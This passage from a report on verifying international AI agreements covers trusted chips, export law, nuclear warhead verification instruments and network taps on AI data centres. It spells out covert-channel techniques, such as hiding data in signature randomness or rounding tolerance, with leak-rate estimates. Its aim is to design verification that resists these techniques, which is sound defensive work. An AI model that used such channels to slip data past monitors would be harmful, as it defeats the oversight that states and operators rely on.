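Germany, an American ally, also objected strongly to TPM 2.0. Its standards body, DIN (2014), asked for the draft to be withdrawn, partly because the computer's owner wouldn't control all the keys and couldn't switch the chip off completely, and because the chip would already be on when the computer arrived. DIN warned that German government systems might end up "under alien control".

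Protectionism explains this poorly, because the German company Infineon was a major supplier of TPMs. Evidently, a state can object to who controls a chip even when its own companies would profit from selling it.

The public specification helped DIN make its case because DIN's experts could point to particular clauses. They noticed, for example, that a chip could comply without implementing every command, and that the draft set no minimum length for RSA keys. DIN argued that such a broad standard no longer guaranteed the properties that had made the older TPM trustworthy. The flexibility that let China use its own algorithms therefore also weakened the standard's guarantees. For AI chips, the states could allow different algorithms but set a minimum strength for each, and require every function needed for verification.

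DIN also objected that the draft referred to a reference implementation that wasn't part of the ISO standard. The draft warned that the reference code probably contained errors, some of which might be exploitable, and that manufacturers didn't have to copy the errors. Two states using a reference implementation would need to agree in advance whether the code or the written specification prevails when they differ.

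Germany is missing from the list of countries that approved the final version. The older edition, ISO/IEC (2009), remained available through 2025 to give users time to tailor their adoption, which met part of DIN's request.

### What American law lets rivals share

US export law treats published information much more leniently than private help or finished chips. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that has been made public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting a file on a public website can meet this condition.

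| Activity | Treatment under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Publishing a specification or chip design for anyone to download | Generally outside the rules, with special conditions for encryption software |
| Showing an unpublished design to Chinese inspectors | An export, which may need a licence |
| Answering a Chinese engineer's question with unpublished know-how | Also an export, which may need a licence |
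| Helping a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips | Americans may need a licence even if the items involved are outside the export rules |
| Discussing a draft standard with a listed company | Allowed without a licence for some technology, under conditions |
| Shipping chips made from a published design | Export controls still apply to the chips |

Since 2021, publishers of encryption source code have had to notify the US government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, which broadly means unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. An open root of trust that uses well-known algorithms should not require notification.

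These rules make publishing a chip's layout more practical than inspection by agreement, because anyone may download it once it is published. This advantage ends when the Chinese engineers ask for help that isn't in the published files, such as how to fix a manufacturing fault.

The restrictions that Commerce introduced in October 2022 on Americans' own activities go further. They cover support for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generations or newer. A guarantee processor made on a 28- or 130-nanometre process would be below that threshold if the factory didn't also make more advanced chips. This is another reason to prefer an older process.

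In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Huawei had already joined the board of the Trusted Computing Group and took part in many other standards bodies. American companies weren't sure whether the restrictions allowed them to answer technical questions from Huawei engineers, and some held back from standards meetings.

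The Commerce Department issued an exception for standards work with Huawei in June 2020, extended it to other listed organisations in September 2022, and revised its definition of standards work in July 2024. The exception covers technology and software subject to only the lightest controls, plus some encryption technology, and participants must intend to publish the resulting standard. American and Chinese engineers could probably use it to agree on message formats and signatures for an open meter, but they couldn't use it to discuss the unpublished design of a leading AI accelerator. Commerce can narrow the exception without a new law, so a long project would need a more durable promise from both governments.

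### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

RISC-V is a published instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. Anyone can design a processor that uses it without paying for a licence. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010, and companies in both the United States and China now build RISC-V chips. OpenTitan's Ibex core and the processor inside Caliptra both use it, so it is already part of the open security hardware that rival states might adopt.

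The foundation that maintained the RISC-V standard announced in 2019 that it would leave the United States. It became RISC-V International, a Swiss association, in March 2020. Some members had worried that American trade policy might disrupt their work, although the foundation said it wasn't responding to any particular restriction.

The move gave the organisation a neutral base but did little to change the law that applied to its members. The published specification was already outside US export controls. American engineers, American companies and unpublished American technology remain subject to those controls wherever the organisation has its office.

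Members of Congress from both parties began calling for restrictions on RISC-V in 2023 because they feared that China was using it to escape its dependence on American chip designs. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on the technology. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but cautioned that a badly designed restriction could harm American companies in the international groups that develop RISC-V.

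McCaul's proposal would be a serious obstacle to a shared security chip. Chinese engineers could keep using every specification already published, but Americans would need permission to help them correct a flaw or agree on the next version. Each country might then make its own changes, and the two versions could become incompatible.

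## Nuclear arms control: instruments two rivals had to trust

Decades before anyone proposed a guarantee processor, American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories were working on instruments that both governments could trust. Most past treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to see. Under a treaty that limited warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a real warhead before its owner got credit for dismantling it. Radiation from the object can show this, but it can also reveal how much plutonium or uranium is inside and how the designers arranged it.

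The state that owns the warhead is called the host. In an AI agreement, the host corresponds to the prover and the inspector to the verifier. Before they use an instrument, the host must be sure that it can't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it shows the true result. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication.

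The host's and the inspector's checks on the instrument make each other harder. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that certification may give the host close access to the instrument without the inspector present, a prime opportunity to tamper with it. After the measurement, the instrument may contain secret data, so the host generally won't let the inspector examine it again.

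### A sensor that the host could read but not forge

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, encountered an early version of this problem while working on a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The monitoring state would put seismic sensors in the host's territory to detect underground explosions, and the sensors would send their data out over the host's communication lines. The monitoring state feared that the host would replace the record of an explosion with one that showed no explosion. The host wanted to read everything the sensors sent, because it feared they would send out other intelligence with the seismic data.

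At the time, the usual way to authenticate a message was to add a pattern that the receiver expected and encrypt the whole thing with a secret key that sender and receiver shared. In an example from Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a 48-bit message ends with 16 zeros, and encryption scrambles all 64 bits together. A forger without the key can only guess, and the chance that a guess decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros is

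2^48 / 2^64 = 1/65,536.

This failed for the test ban because the host needed the key to read the data, and with the key it could also encrypt a false reading that ended in the right zeros. The monitoring state could change the key for every message and hand over each old key afterwards, but by then any hidden intelligence would have left the country. Simmons thought this could be an unacceptable risk for the host if the message was very long.

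With public-key cryptography, the sensor encrypted with a secret key, and the host received a different key that could only decrypt. The host could therefore read each message before forwarding it but couldn't forge one. Monitoring stations for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty now sign their data with public-key signatures, although the treaty has never entered into force.

### How a signature can hide a message

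Simmons also found a flaw in this solution. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would need signed messages that the United States couldn't forge. But a signature that secretly carried even ten extra bits could identify a silo, since 2^10 is 1,024. The two countries never used the scheme. Simmons gave its high cost as the reason, according to the blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018).

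He called the hidden route a subliminal channel. In the simplest version, the sensor has two secret keys, and the host's key decrypts a message encrypted with either one to the same text. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1, and the host reads the message it expected in both cases.

Digital signatures can hide much more. In a scheme that Taher ElGamal had recently invented, everyone knows a prime number p and a base w. The signer has a secret key u and publishes k = w^u (mod p), meaning the remainder after division by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes x = w^r (mod p), and finds the y that satisfies

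m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair x and y. Anyone can check it without knowing u or r, because

k^x × x^y = w^(ux + ry) = w^m (mod p).

Nobody checks that r was random. A dishonest signer can use a hidden message in place of r, and an accomplice who knows u can recover it by solving the first equation:

r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1).

Suppose p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, so k = 17. To sign a reading of 13 and hide the number 3 in the signature, the sensor computes x = 10 and y = 3. The host computes 17^10 × 10^3 and 5^13 (mod 23), gets 21 both times, and accepts the signature. The accomplice computes (13 − 70) / 3 (mod 22) and gets 3. Simmons argued that with numbers of realistic size, detecting the channel would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme.

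An accomplice who doesn't know u can still receive a few bits. The signer tries values of r until the last ten bits of x match the message, which takes about 1,000 attempts.

This matters for AI chips because many of them sign attestations with ECDSA, a descendant of ElGamal's scheme. Each signature in a common version of ECDSA can hide about 256 bits. If 10,000 chips each signed a report every second, they could leak a one-terabyte model in about 36 days. With hourly reports they would need more than 350 years, but a single signature is enough to leak the 256-bit key that encrypts the model.

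Reviewers could see from an open design's source code where r comes from, but not whether the chip's physical random-number generator had been sabotaged. A better remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, such as RSA with fixed padding, because the signer then has nothing to choose. Two states could require such a scheme in their specification.

Simmons's paper also contains a warning about new cryptography. He had shown how to hide messages in two recent signature schemes, and J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes in the week after Simmons presented the work.

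### Instruments that answer yes or no

Unlike a seismic reading, a warhead's radiation spectrum has to stay secret, so weapons laboratories developed information barriers. These take the measurement, analyse it inside a closed system and display only a result such as pass or fail. Some barriers test agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Others compare the new measurement with a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real.

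The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scientists at VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, designed an attribute system called AVNG with support from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories. It tested whether plutonium was present, whether there were more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material.

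AVNG was unfinished when the initiative ended, and the two governments completed it under another agreement. Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that an American and Russian audience saw AVNG work at Sarov in June 2009, on reference samples containing several kilograms of plutonium. The demonstration covered a secure mode and an open mode. The open mode lets inspectors see the full measurement of unclassified material, so they can check the instrument before the barrier hides the data.

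| System | Who built it, and with what | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| AVNG | VNIIEF, with support from two US laboratories | Shown to Americans and Russians at Sarov in 2009 |
| AMS/IB | Three US laboratories, using five computers with Intel 386 and 486 processors | Tested six plutonium attributes in front of Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000 |
| TRIS | Sandia, using two computers in a tamper-proof case | Identified real weapons and components at Pantex, a US weapons plant |
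| UK-Norway barrier | Researchers from both countries, using custom modules made from commercial parts | Tried on a mock bomb containing cobalt-60 and sodium-22 |
| Chinese attribute system | China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry | Completed in 2011, with six plutonium attributes |

None of these systems verified a warhead under a treaty. American and Russian officials had discussed using attribute measurements at Mayak, a Russian storage site, to confirm that plutonium came from weapons. Russia then decided to store only plutonium it had already converted to unclassified forms, so the measurements could no longer show its origin.

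The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project in which a state with nuclear weapons and one without developed an information barrier together. It also came closest to an open reference design, because the researchers published the software and circuit diagrams. But the processor was an ATmega2560, a commercial microcontroller whose maker didn't publish the chip's circuits.

American engineers tried a different way to gain trust with a later attribute system, NG-AMS. They bought ordinary commercial parts without revealing their purpose and chose among them at random, so that a saboteur wouldn't know which ones to alter. This gave some protection against the supplier, but the main computer ran Windows XP Embedded, a large proprietary operating system that a foreign inspector would find very hard to check.

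*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that information barriers shift the verification problem from the warhead to the electronics. The host will probably supply the components, so inspectors have to check them for Trojans. In the workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods* (INMM, 2014), Sébastien Philippe and his colleagues suggest that both sides design the circuits together and that the inspector pick one of ten finished units at random and take apart the rest. They consider Trojans added during manufacture the hardest to catch, since these may switch on only during the inspection.

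### A processor older than the motive to tamper

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid this problem by using an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. They argue that nobody at the time would have planted a back door to defeat a warhead inspection system that hadn't been invented yet. The processor is also so limited that a saboteur would struggle to hide anything useful in its software.

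The maker of the 6502 never published the original design. Enthusiasts photographed the chip, worked out every connection and later built a replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think it may be the best-understood microprocessor at this level. Openness therefore doesn't always require the vendor's cooperation, though in this case it took a very simple chip and decades of interest.

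Their prototype counts gamma rays at different energies and sorts them into 12 broad bands. It then compares the counts, M, with the counts in the template, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T, added up over the 12 bands.

A large result means the objects differ. The prototype collects 262,144 gamma rays per measurement, which takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 a second. In tests of 150 measurements each, the results for a matching source were clearly separate from those for a source with weak caesium-137 added. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and Kütt and Glaser published the designs of the two circuit boards they added.

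They tested only small laboratory sources, so this shows that an old computer can do the calculation but not that a weapons state would accept it. One added board also contains a ready-made high-voltage module, though they say engineers could replace it with separate parts.

The argument from age also has a weakness, because factories still make the 6502 and a state could put a modern chip in an old-looking package. Inspectors would have to establish that the processor was really old, or compare it with the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser propose X-ray microscopy for this, and imaging a 6502 should be far easier than imaging a modern chip.

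The rest of the computer needs checking too. An Apple IIe's 64 kilobytes of main memory take over 500,000 transistors, more than 100 times the processor's 4,237. The processor's count therefore understates the work, although memory has a regular pattern that makes irregularities easier to spot.

### Five hundred parts and no software

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, removed the processor from the information barrier. Their public design uses about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to test individually.

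The instrument fires pulses of neutrons through an object and times their arrival at a detector. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, which would otherwise arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit therefore counts arrivals between 54 and 58 microseconds, and again between 95 and 105 microseconds, when uranium absorbs little. It blocks everything else, and the inspector sees only the two totals, displayed in binary on a row of lights.

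The ratio of the totals was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The gap was six times the statistical uncertainty. Only 15 of the parts carry the full detector signal, so the host can concentrate its search for leaks on those.

Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part, and they haven't worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron generator. The generator's output also varied by more than 15% on one day, and the main result uses only the two days without this problem. The test objects were simple plates, and the group hasn't yet tested the circuit against a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

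They suggest that the inspector supply n copies of the equipment and the host take apart all but two. They put the chance that a malicious substitution escapes detection at 2/[n(n − 1)], or 2.2% for ten copies, which is the chance that two doctored copies both survive. If the inspector doctored only one, its chance of surviving would be 2/n, or 20%. Comparing the two remaining copies' readings might reveal that one falsified results, but not that one only leaked secrets, which is the host's main worry about equipment from the inspector.

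### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

Philippe and his colleagues wanted an instrument that never recorded secrets, unlike an information barrier, which records them and then hides them. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

They explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to show Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, X, without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 − X marbles. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both buckets and learns nothing about X. If the cups differ, she has at most a 50% chance of having matched the buckets to his choice. After five rounds, the chance of catching her is at least

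1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The host preloads sets of detectors with the reverse of the warhead's neutron image, and the inspector chooses which set to use with the template and which with the warhead under test. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 400 neutrons through to one detector. The host preloads that detector with 600. If a fake lets through 550, the total is 1,150. The excess of 150 is nearly five times the normal random variation of about 32.

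The random variation could also reveal something about the warhead's design, so the numbers the host preloads must be noisy too. If they have the right distribution, the inspector sees only ordinary scatter around 1,000, whatever the design.

The detectors are tubes of gel, with no electronics, in which neutrons form visible bubbles. After an honest test they contain no secret information, so the inspector can take them away and study them. This removes the worst problem with an electronic barrier. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then showed experimentally that such detectors could compare two objects without revealing their shape or composition.

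The method still requires an electronically controlled neutron generator, though this holds no classified data. If the host accidentally misplaces a detector, the image may reveal part of the design. The inspector also needs some other reason to believe the template is a real warhead, such as having picked it at random from a deployed missile.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) demonstrated a physical form of encryption that protects the measurement. The host adds a foil that also absorbs neutrons. The inspector doesn't know what the foil contains, so can't work out how much of the absorption comes from the warhead. Kowitt and colleagues used a similar foil as a second layer of protection.

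### Whether three decades of work failed

nacicankaya writes that arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronic systems both sides could trust, "and failed". The post quotes "one review" as saying that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". It doesn't name the review. The conference version of Yan and Glaser's survey is an obvious candidate but doesn't contain the sentence, so its origin remains unclear. It shouldn't be cited as the settled view of the field.

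The statement is still right if "proving" means strict proof. Formal verification can prove properties of a design, but no inspection can rule out every hidden change to the finished chip. Kowitt and colleagues are too pessimistic about detection when they go further and say that inspectors can't currently confirm the absence of undeclared logic in chips with features of about 50 nanometres. In the red-team experiment on chip imaging, inspectors found all ten alterations to a 40-nanometre chip, although they had to destroy the chip to do it.

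Treaties have also used electronics without such proof. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could use simple neutron detectors with commercial counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, the inspectors mostly checked that the detectors responded to a known radioactive source and did little or nothing to test the counter's software for tampering. A neutron count was easier for both sides to accept because it reveals much less than a full spectrum.

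Calling the whole record a failure is too strong. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that a template system has confirmed the identity of plutonium components inside containers at Pantex since 1994. But there the United States was checking its own weapons, so this is weak evidence that a rival would trust the result. AVNG is stronger evidence because Russians built it with American help and both sides saw it work.

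Kütt and Glaser set a higher standard. The host must have no objection to measurements on classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, which could require direct access to the equipment afterwards. They say that no system with an information barrier has met both conditions. But Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement, so no treaty has tested such a system. A lack of political demand may partly explain why no design has been accepted in 30 years, but that record is still discouraging for anyone who wants an accepted design for AI within five years.

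*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than what states have already managed in nuclear arms control. But those successes didn't depend on a jointly trusted instrument for examining warheads. The preparations the paper calls for include secure and affordable ways to check hardware while preserving privacy, a problem the nuclear laboratories never settled.

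*Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking an instrument for tampering by giving it many varied inputs and looking for unexpected differences in how it responds. This can test the detector, circuits and software together. It would probably miss a Trojan that waits for one particular 64-bit value, because trying every value at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years.

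### Where AI chips differ

A warhead instrument has a much easier job than a guarantee processor.

| | Kütt and Glaser's prototype | Guarantee processor for an AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Data to handle | At most 20,000 bytes a second | Up to 128 billion bytes a second on an H100's link to its server |
| Complexity | 4,237 transistors in the processor | Unknown, but it must monitor a chip with 80 billion |
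| Number needed | A few, which inspectors can carry between warheads | Thousands, each staying with its accelerators |
| Time in use | Minutes, with both sides present | Years, mostly unattended |
| Software | About 4,000 bytes, which need not change | Firmware that needs regular security updates |

That link, called PCIe, can carry more than six million times as much data as the old computer could accept, so a vintage processor can't sit in an accelerator's data path. A simple meter needs a circuit closer in size to the vintage processor. Each of Petrie's proposed security blocks would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, less than ten times as many as the 6502. Two states could put such a circuit on a separate chip made with an old process and inspect it thoroughly, but the chip would still depend on the accelerator for the numbers it counted.

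When a treaty needs only a few instruments, the states can afford to take apart nine for every one they use. Doing the same for 10,000 guarantee processors would mean making 100,000, so the states would have to rely on small samples instead.

Updates may be the hardest difference to manage. Kütt and Glaser were exploring whether punched cards could hold the program, which would let both sides see every bit and make secret changes difficult. A guarantee processor can't work that way if its owner has to fix security flaws or the states want to change the rules. Both sides would have to repeat at least part of their certification and authentication for every update.

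AI verification has one advantage over warhead inspection, because inspectors can repeat a computation but can't copy a warhead. They can run a harmless test program on the same chips, or rerun part of a declared training job elsewhere and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that rerunning training elsewhere needs computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They think physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Other researchers propose network taps that don't need a chip both sides trust.

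The political comparison is weaker than the technical one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A state that expects to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has less reason to accept limits, even if it fully trusts the instruments.

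## Data-centre network taps that need no jointly trusted chip

Nuclear laboratories spent decades looking for an electronic instrument that two rivals could both trust. Two AI proposals from 2026 try to avoid needing one. They would place network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, on the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world. Each state would check the results on hardware it chose or built, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

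*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap called the Secure Gateway Device. Naci Cankaya, whose blog nacicankaya is quoted earlier, also wrote *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which describes a whole inspection system built around such taps. The overview is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

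The taps are meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving the building, although they don't stop anyone from running the job. A model that the operator can't get out of the building is of limited use.

Network taps work best for inference, which means running a finished model. A group of a few hundred accelerators can do this by itself, and what needs to cross its boundary is mostly prompts, answers and files. Training connects many more accelerators over much faster internal links, so the states would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or tap those links too. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests recording traffic on randomly chosen internal fibres, so that the operator can't predict which one the verifier will look at.

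### How the gateway records traffic

The Secure Gateway Device handles outgoing traffic roughly like this:

1. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibre, so that each side can watch what goes through.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites any part of a packet's header that the sender could use to hide a message. For example, a server opening a connection can typically choose among 28,232 port numbers, which is enough to hide almost 15 bits. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a signal.
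3. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets.
4. Another splitter gives the prover a copy of the hash. The prover computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the verifier's processor sent nothing else.
5. The prover's own equipment receives the hash and retransmits it at a time the verifier's processor can't control. This stops the processor from hiding a message in the timing or colour of the light. A further splitter lets the processor check that the prover forwarded the right hash.
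6. Both sides store the hash and note when it arrived. Only the prover keeps the data behind it.

The warden needs random numbers for the second step, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore choose them together. Suppose the prover picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110. Each first commits to its number by sending a hash, then reveals it. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, and get 1101. Neither side could steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. (In practice the numbers would be much longer, since anyone could guess a four-bit number from its hash.)

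The number of packets per hash also affects secrecy. A language model builds its answers from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matched. Hashing 100 packets together creates far too many possible combinations to try.

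### Who trusts which part

| Part | Who relies on it or supplies it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Both sides | Both can inspect them |
| Active warden | Both sides | Each compares its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Hash processor | Verifier | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Retransmitter | Prover | The verifier's processor compares what it sent with what came out |
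| Small computers that judge re-run jobs | One for each side and one for a third party | No result leaves unless they agree |
| Fast accelerators that re-run jobs | Neither side has to trust them | They never see the answer they are supposed to produce |

Only the optical parts need to satisfy both states. The simplest kind of splitter is two strands of glass fused so that some of the light passes from one to the other. It has no transistors or memory, so it has no logic in which a saboteur could hide a trigger. Inspectors can examine the glass under a microscope. Cankaya also wants the parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can demand one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

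Inspectors would still have to open some of the casings, because someone could hide electronics around the glass. The receivers that turn light into bits contain complicated chips, so each side has to supply its own. Splitting the light also weakens it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, leaves open whether the fastest internal links would need an amplifier after the splitter, which would be one more active component to inspect.

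### How the states re-run a job

The verifier learns almost nothing from the hashes alone, so it picks some at random and challenges the prover to account for them. The data goes to an isolated facility inside the prover's data centre, so secrets don't have to leave the site.

The facility has three small clusters, each made by a different supplier. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks that the data matches the hash, then runs the declared model on the declared prompts and compares the answer. It can also check whether the job was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list. If all three clusters agree, they release a result to both states. When nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the hash that the verifier asked about.

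Running a large model takes powerful accelerators, which neither state can fully inspect. In each cluster, a small trusted computer therefore sends the inputs to an ordinary accelerator but withholds the answer the prover claimed. A sabotaged accelerator hasn't seen that answer, so it can match it only by doing the calculation correctly.

### A declared job and an undeclared one

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 frames (the packets of an Ethernet network), and each frame carries one token. Two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover hands over both prompts and answers. The facility re-runs the prompts, rebuilds the 150 frames and gets the same hash, so the job passes.

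If the operator has secretly trained a model and replaces those last 30 frames with a piece of it, the tap will have hashed the real traffic before the challenge comes. The operator then has two bad options.

| What the prover hands over | Matches the hash? | Matches the re-run? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared job: the two real answers | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Undeclared job: the traffic that really left | Yes | No | Fail |
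| Undeclared job: the answers that should have left | No | Yes | Fail |

Thirty frames of 200 bytes each hold only about 6,000 bytes. A stolen one-terabyte model would fill 5 billion frames. At the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would send about 17 trillion frames a day, so the model would make up 0.029% of one day's traffic. By the sampling formula used for doctored chips, the verifier would need about 10,400 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching it.

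Spreading the theft over ten days wouldn't help the operator if the verifier kept checking at that rate. Each check would be a tenth as likely to find something, but the verifier would make ten times as many. The daily checks would cover about 1.6 million tokens, which one accelerator could generate in 13 minutes at the assumed 2,000 tokens per second. Real checks would take longer, because the facility also has to process the prompts and may have to use slower methods, but the workload looks manageable.

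This example doesn't cover an undeclared job that sends nothing out. One defence is to calculate from the declared jobs how busy the accelerators should have been and look for unexplained capacity. Another is a memory wipe, in which the verifier fills the machines' memory with random data and then asks them to return random pieces of it quickly. If they do so in time, there was no room left for a hidden model.

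### What the system might cost

| Item | Estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 40 gigabytes per second |
| Data the prover keeps for a year | 1,260 petabytes |
| Hard disks for that data | About €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's cost |
| Hashes the verifier keeps for a year | 200 petabytes, with one hash per frame |
| Programmable chip that could hash the traffic | About $4,000 |
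| Developing a demonstration device | A small team of engineers for a few months |

Using one hash for every 150 frames would reduce the verifier's 200 petabytes to about 1.3 petabytes. Most of the other figures are also meant as upper limits, because they are calculated as if each token were sent in its own 200-byte package, which is inefficient.

One assumption could make the estimate too low. It counts only the answers that customers receive, but a data centre also sends out other traffic, such as files and maintenance data, and nobody has published a good breakdown of it. If the total were ten times as large, the disks would cost €225 million. Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance depends on keeping the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

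The performance figures also need testing in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software, at 39 megabits per second, about 8,000 times slower than the traffic in their estimate. Precedents for its parts are encouraging, since stock exchanges already record trades with taps built from programmable chips, and other researchers have built wardens that work at 100 gigabits per second.

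### What has to be true for it to work

The gateway has to be the only way for data to leave the data centre, but a server could also send messages by radio, through the power supply or through changes in temperature. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that states can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because such leaks are useless for ordinary training spread across several sites. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

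That is reassuring about stolen models but much less so about short secrets. A 2,000-word summary of a research result contains roughly 100,000 bits and could leak out in under two minutes. If the operator used its accelerators for secret AI research, the most valuable product might be a few pages of text. Cankaya and colleagues recognise hidden computing combined with a tiny outgoing signal as the remaining risk, and say other checks have to address it.

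Both states also have to control physical access, because a network tap can't detect data that a technician carries out on a disk. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they handle and how the cables run. The re-run facility needs stricter protection than the data centre because it contains both the verifier's programmable computers and the prover's secrets. It may be only three racks, which would make it easier to guard.

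Re-running a job has to give almost exactly the original answer. This is harder than it sounds, because accelerators round their results and the order of the sums can matter. With four significant digits, for instance,

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001.

Differences like this can occasionally change which token a model picks. If the facility tolerates these changes, the operator can hide messages by choosing between answers that would all pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 accelerators working at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. The random checks above wouldn't catch this, because every altered answer would be within the tolerance.

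The remedy is to reproduce the original rounding. The prover would record the accelerator model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya says a facility with this information can repeat the arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware, and has demonstrated the method on a small model with 4 billion parameters. The demonstration software wasn't built for speed, so it isn't yet clear how well the method would work on a frontier model.

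Even an exact method will sometimes fail for innocent reasons, such as a faulty memory chip. If one check in 10,000 failed this way, a verifier making 10,400 checks a day would see about one false alarm daily. The states would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch before accusing anyone of cheating.

Finally, taps can't reveal a data centre that nobody has declared. Both proposals leave that problem to other methods.

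### What openness still contributes

Cankaya and colleagues expect the gateway's specification to be fully open source. The prover must know exactly which bytes go into each hash to recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier's processor is working as specified. Rival states could share the specification privately, but they would gain little by hiding it, since security doesn't depend on keeping the prover from knowing how the tap works.

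A public reference implementation would be useful mainly for testing. Each state could build its own tap, feed it the same sample traffic as the reference, and check that the hashes match. Building separate versions is much more practical for a tap than for a guarantee processor because a tap does so little. Cankaya wants the tap's logic fixed in the circuit, with no software and no function that interprets the traffic.

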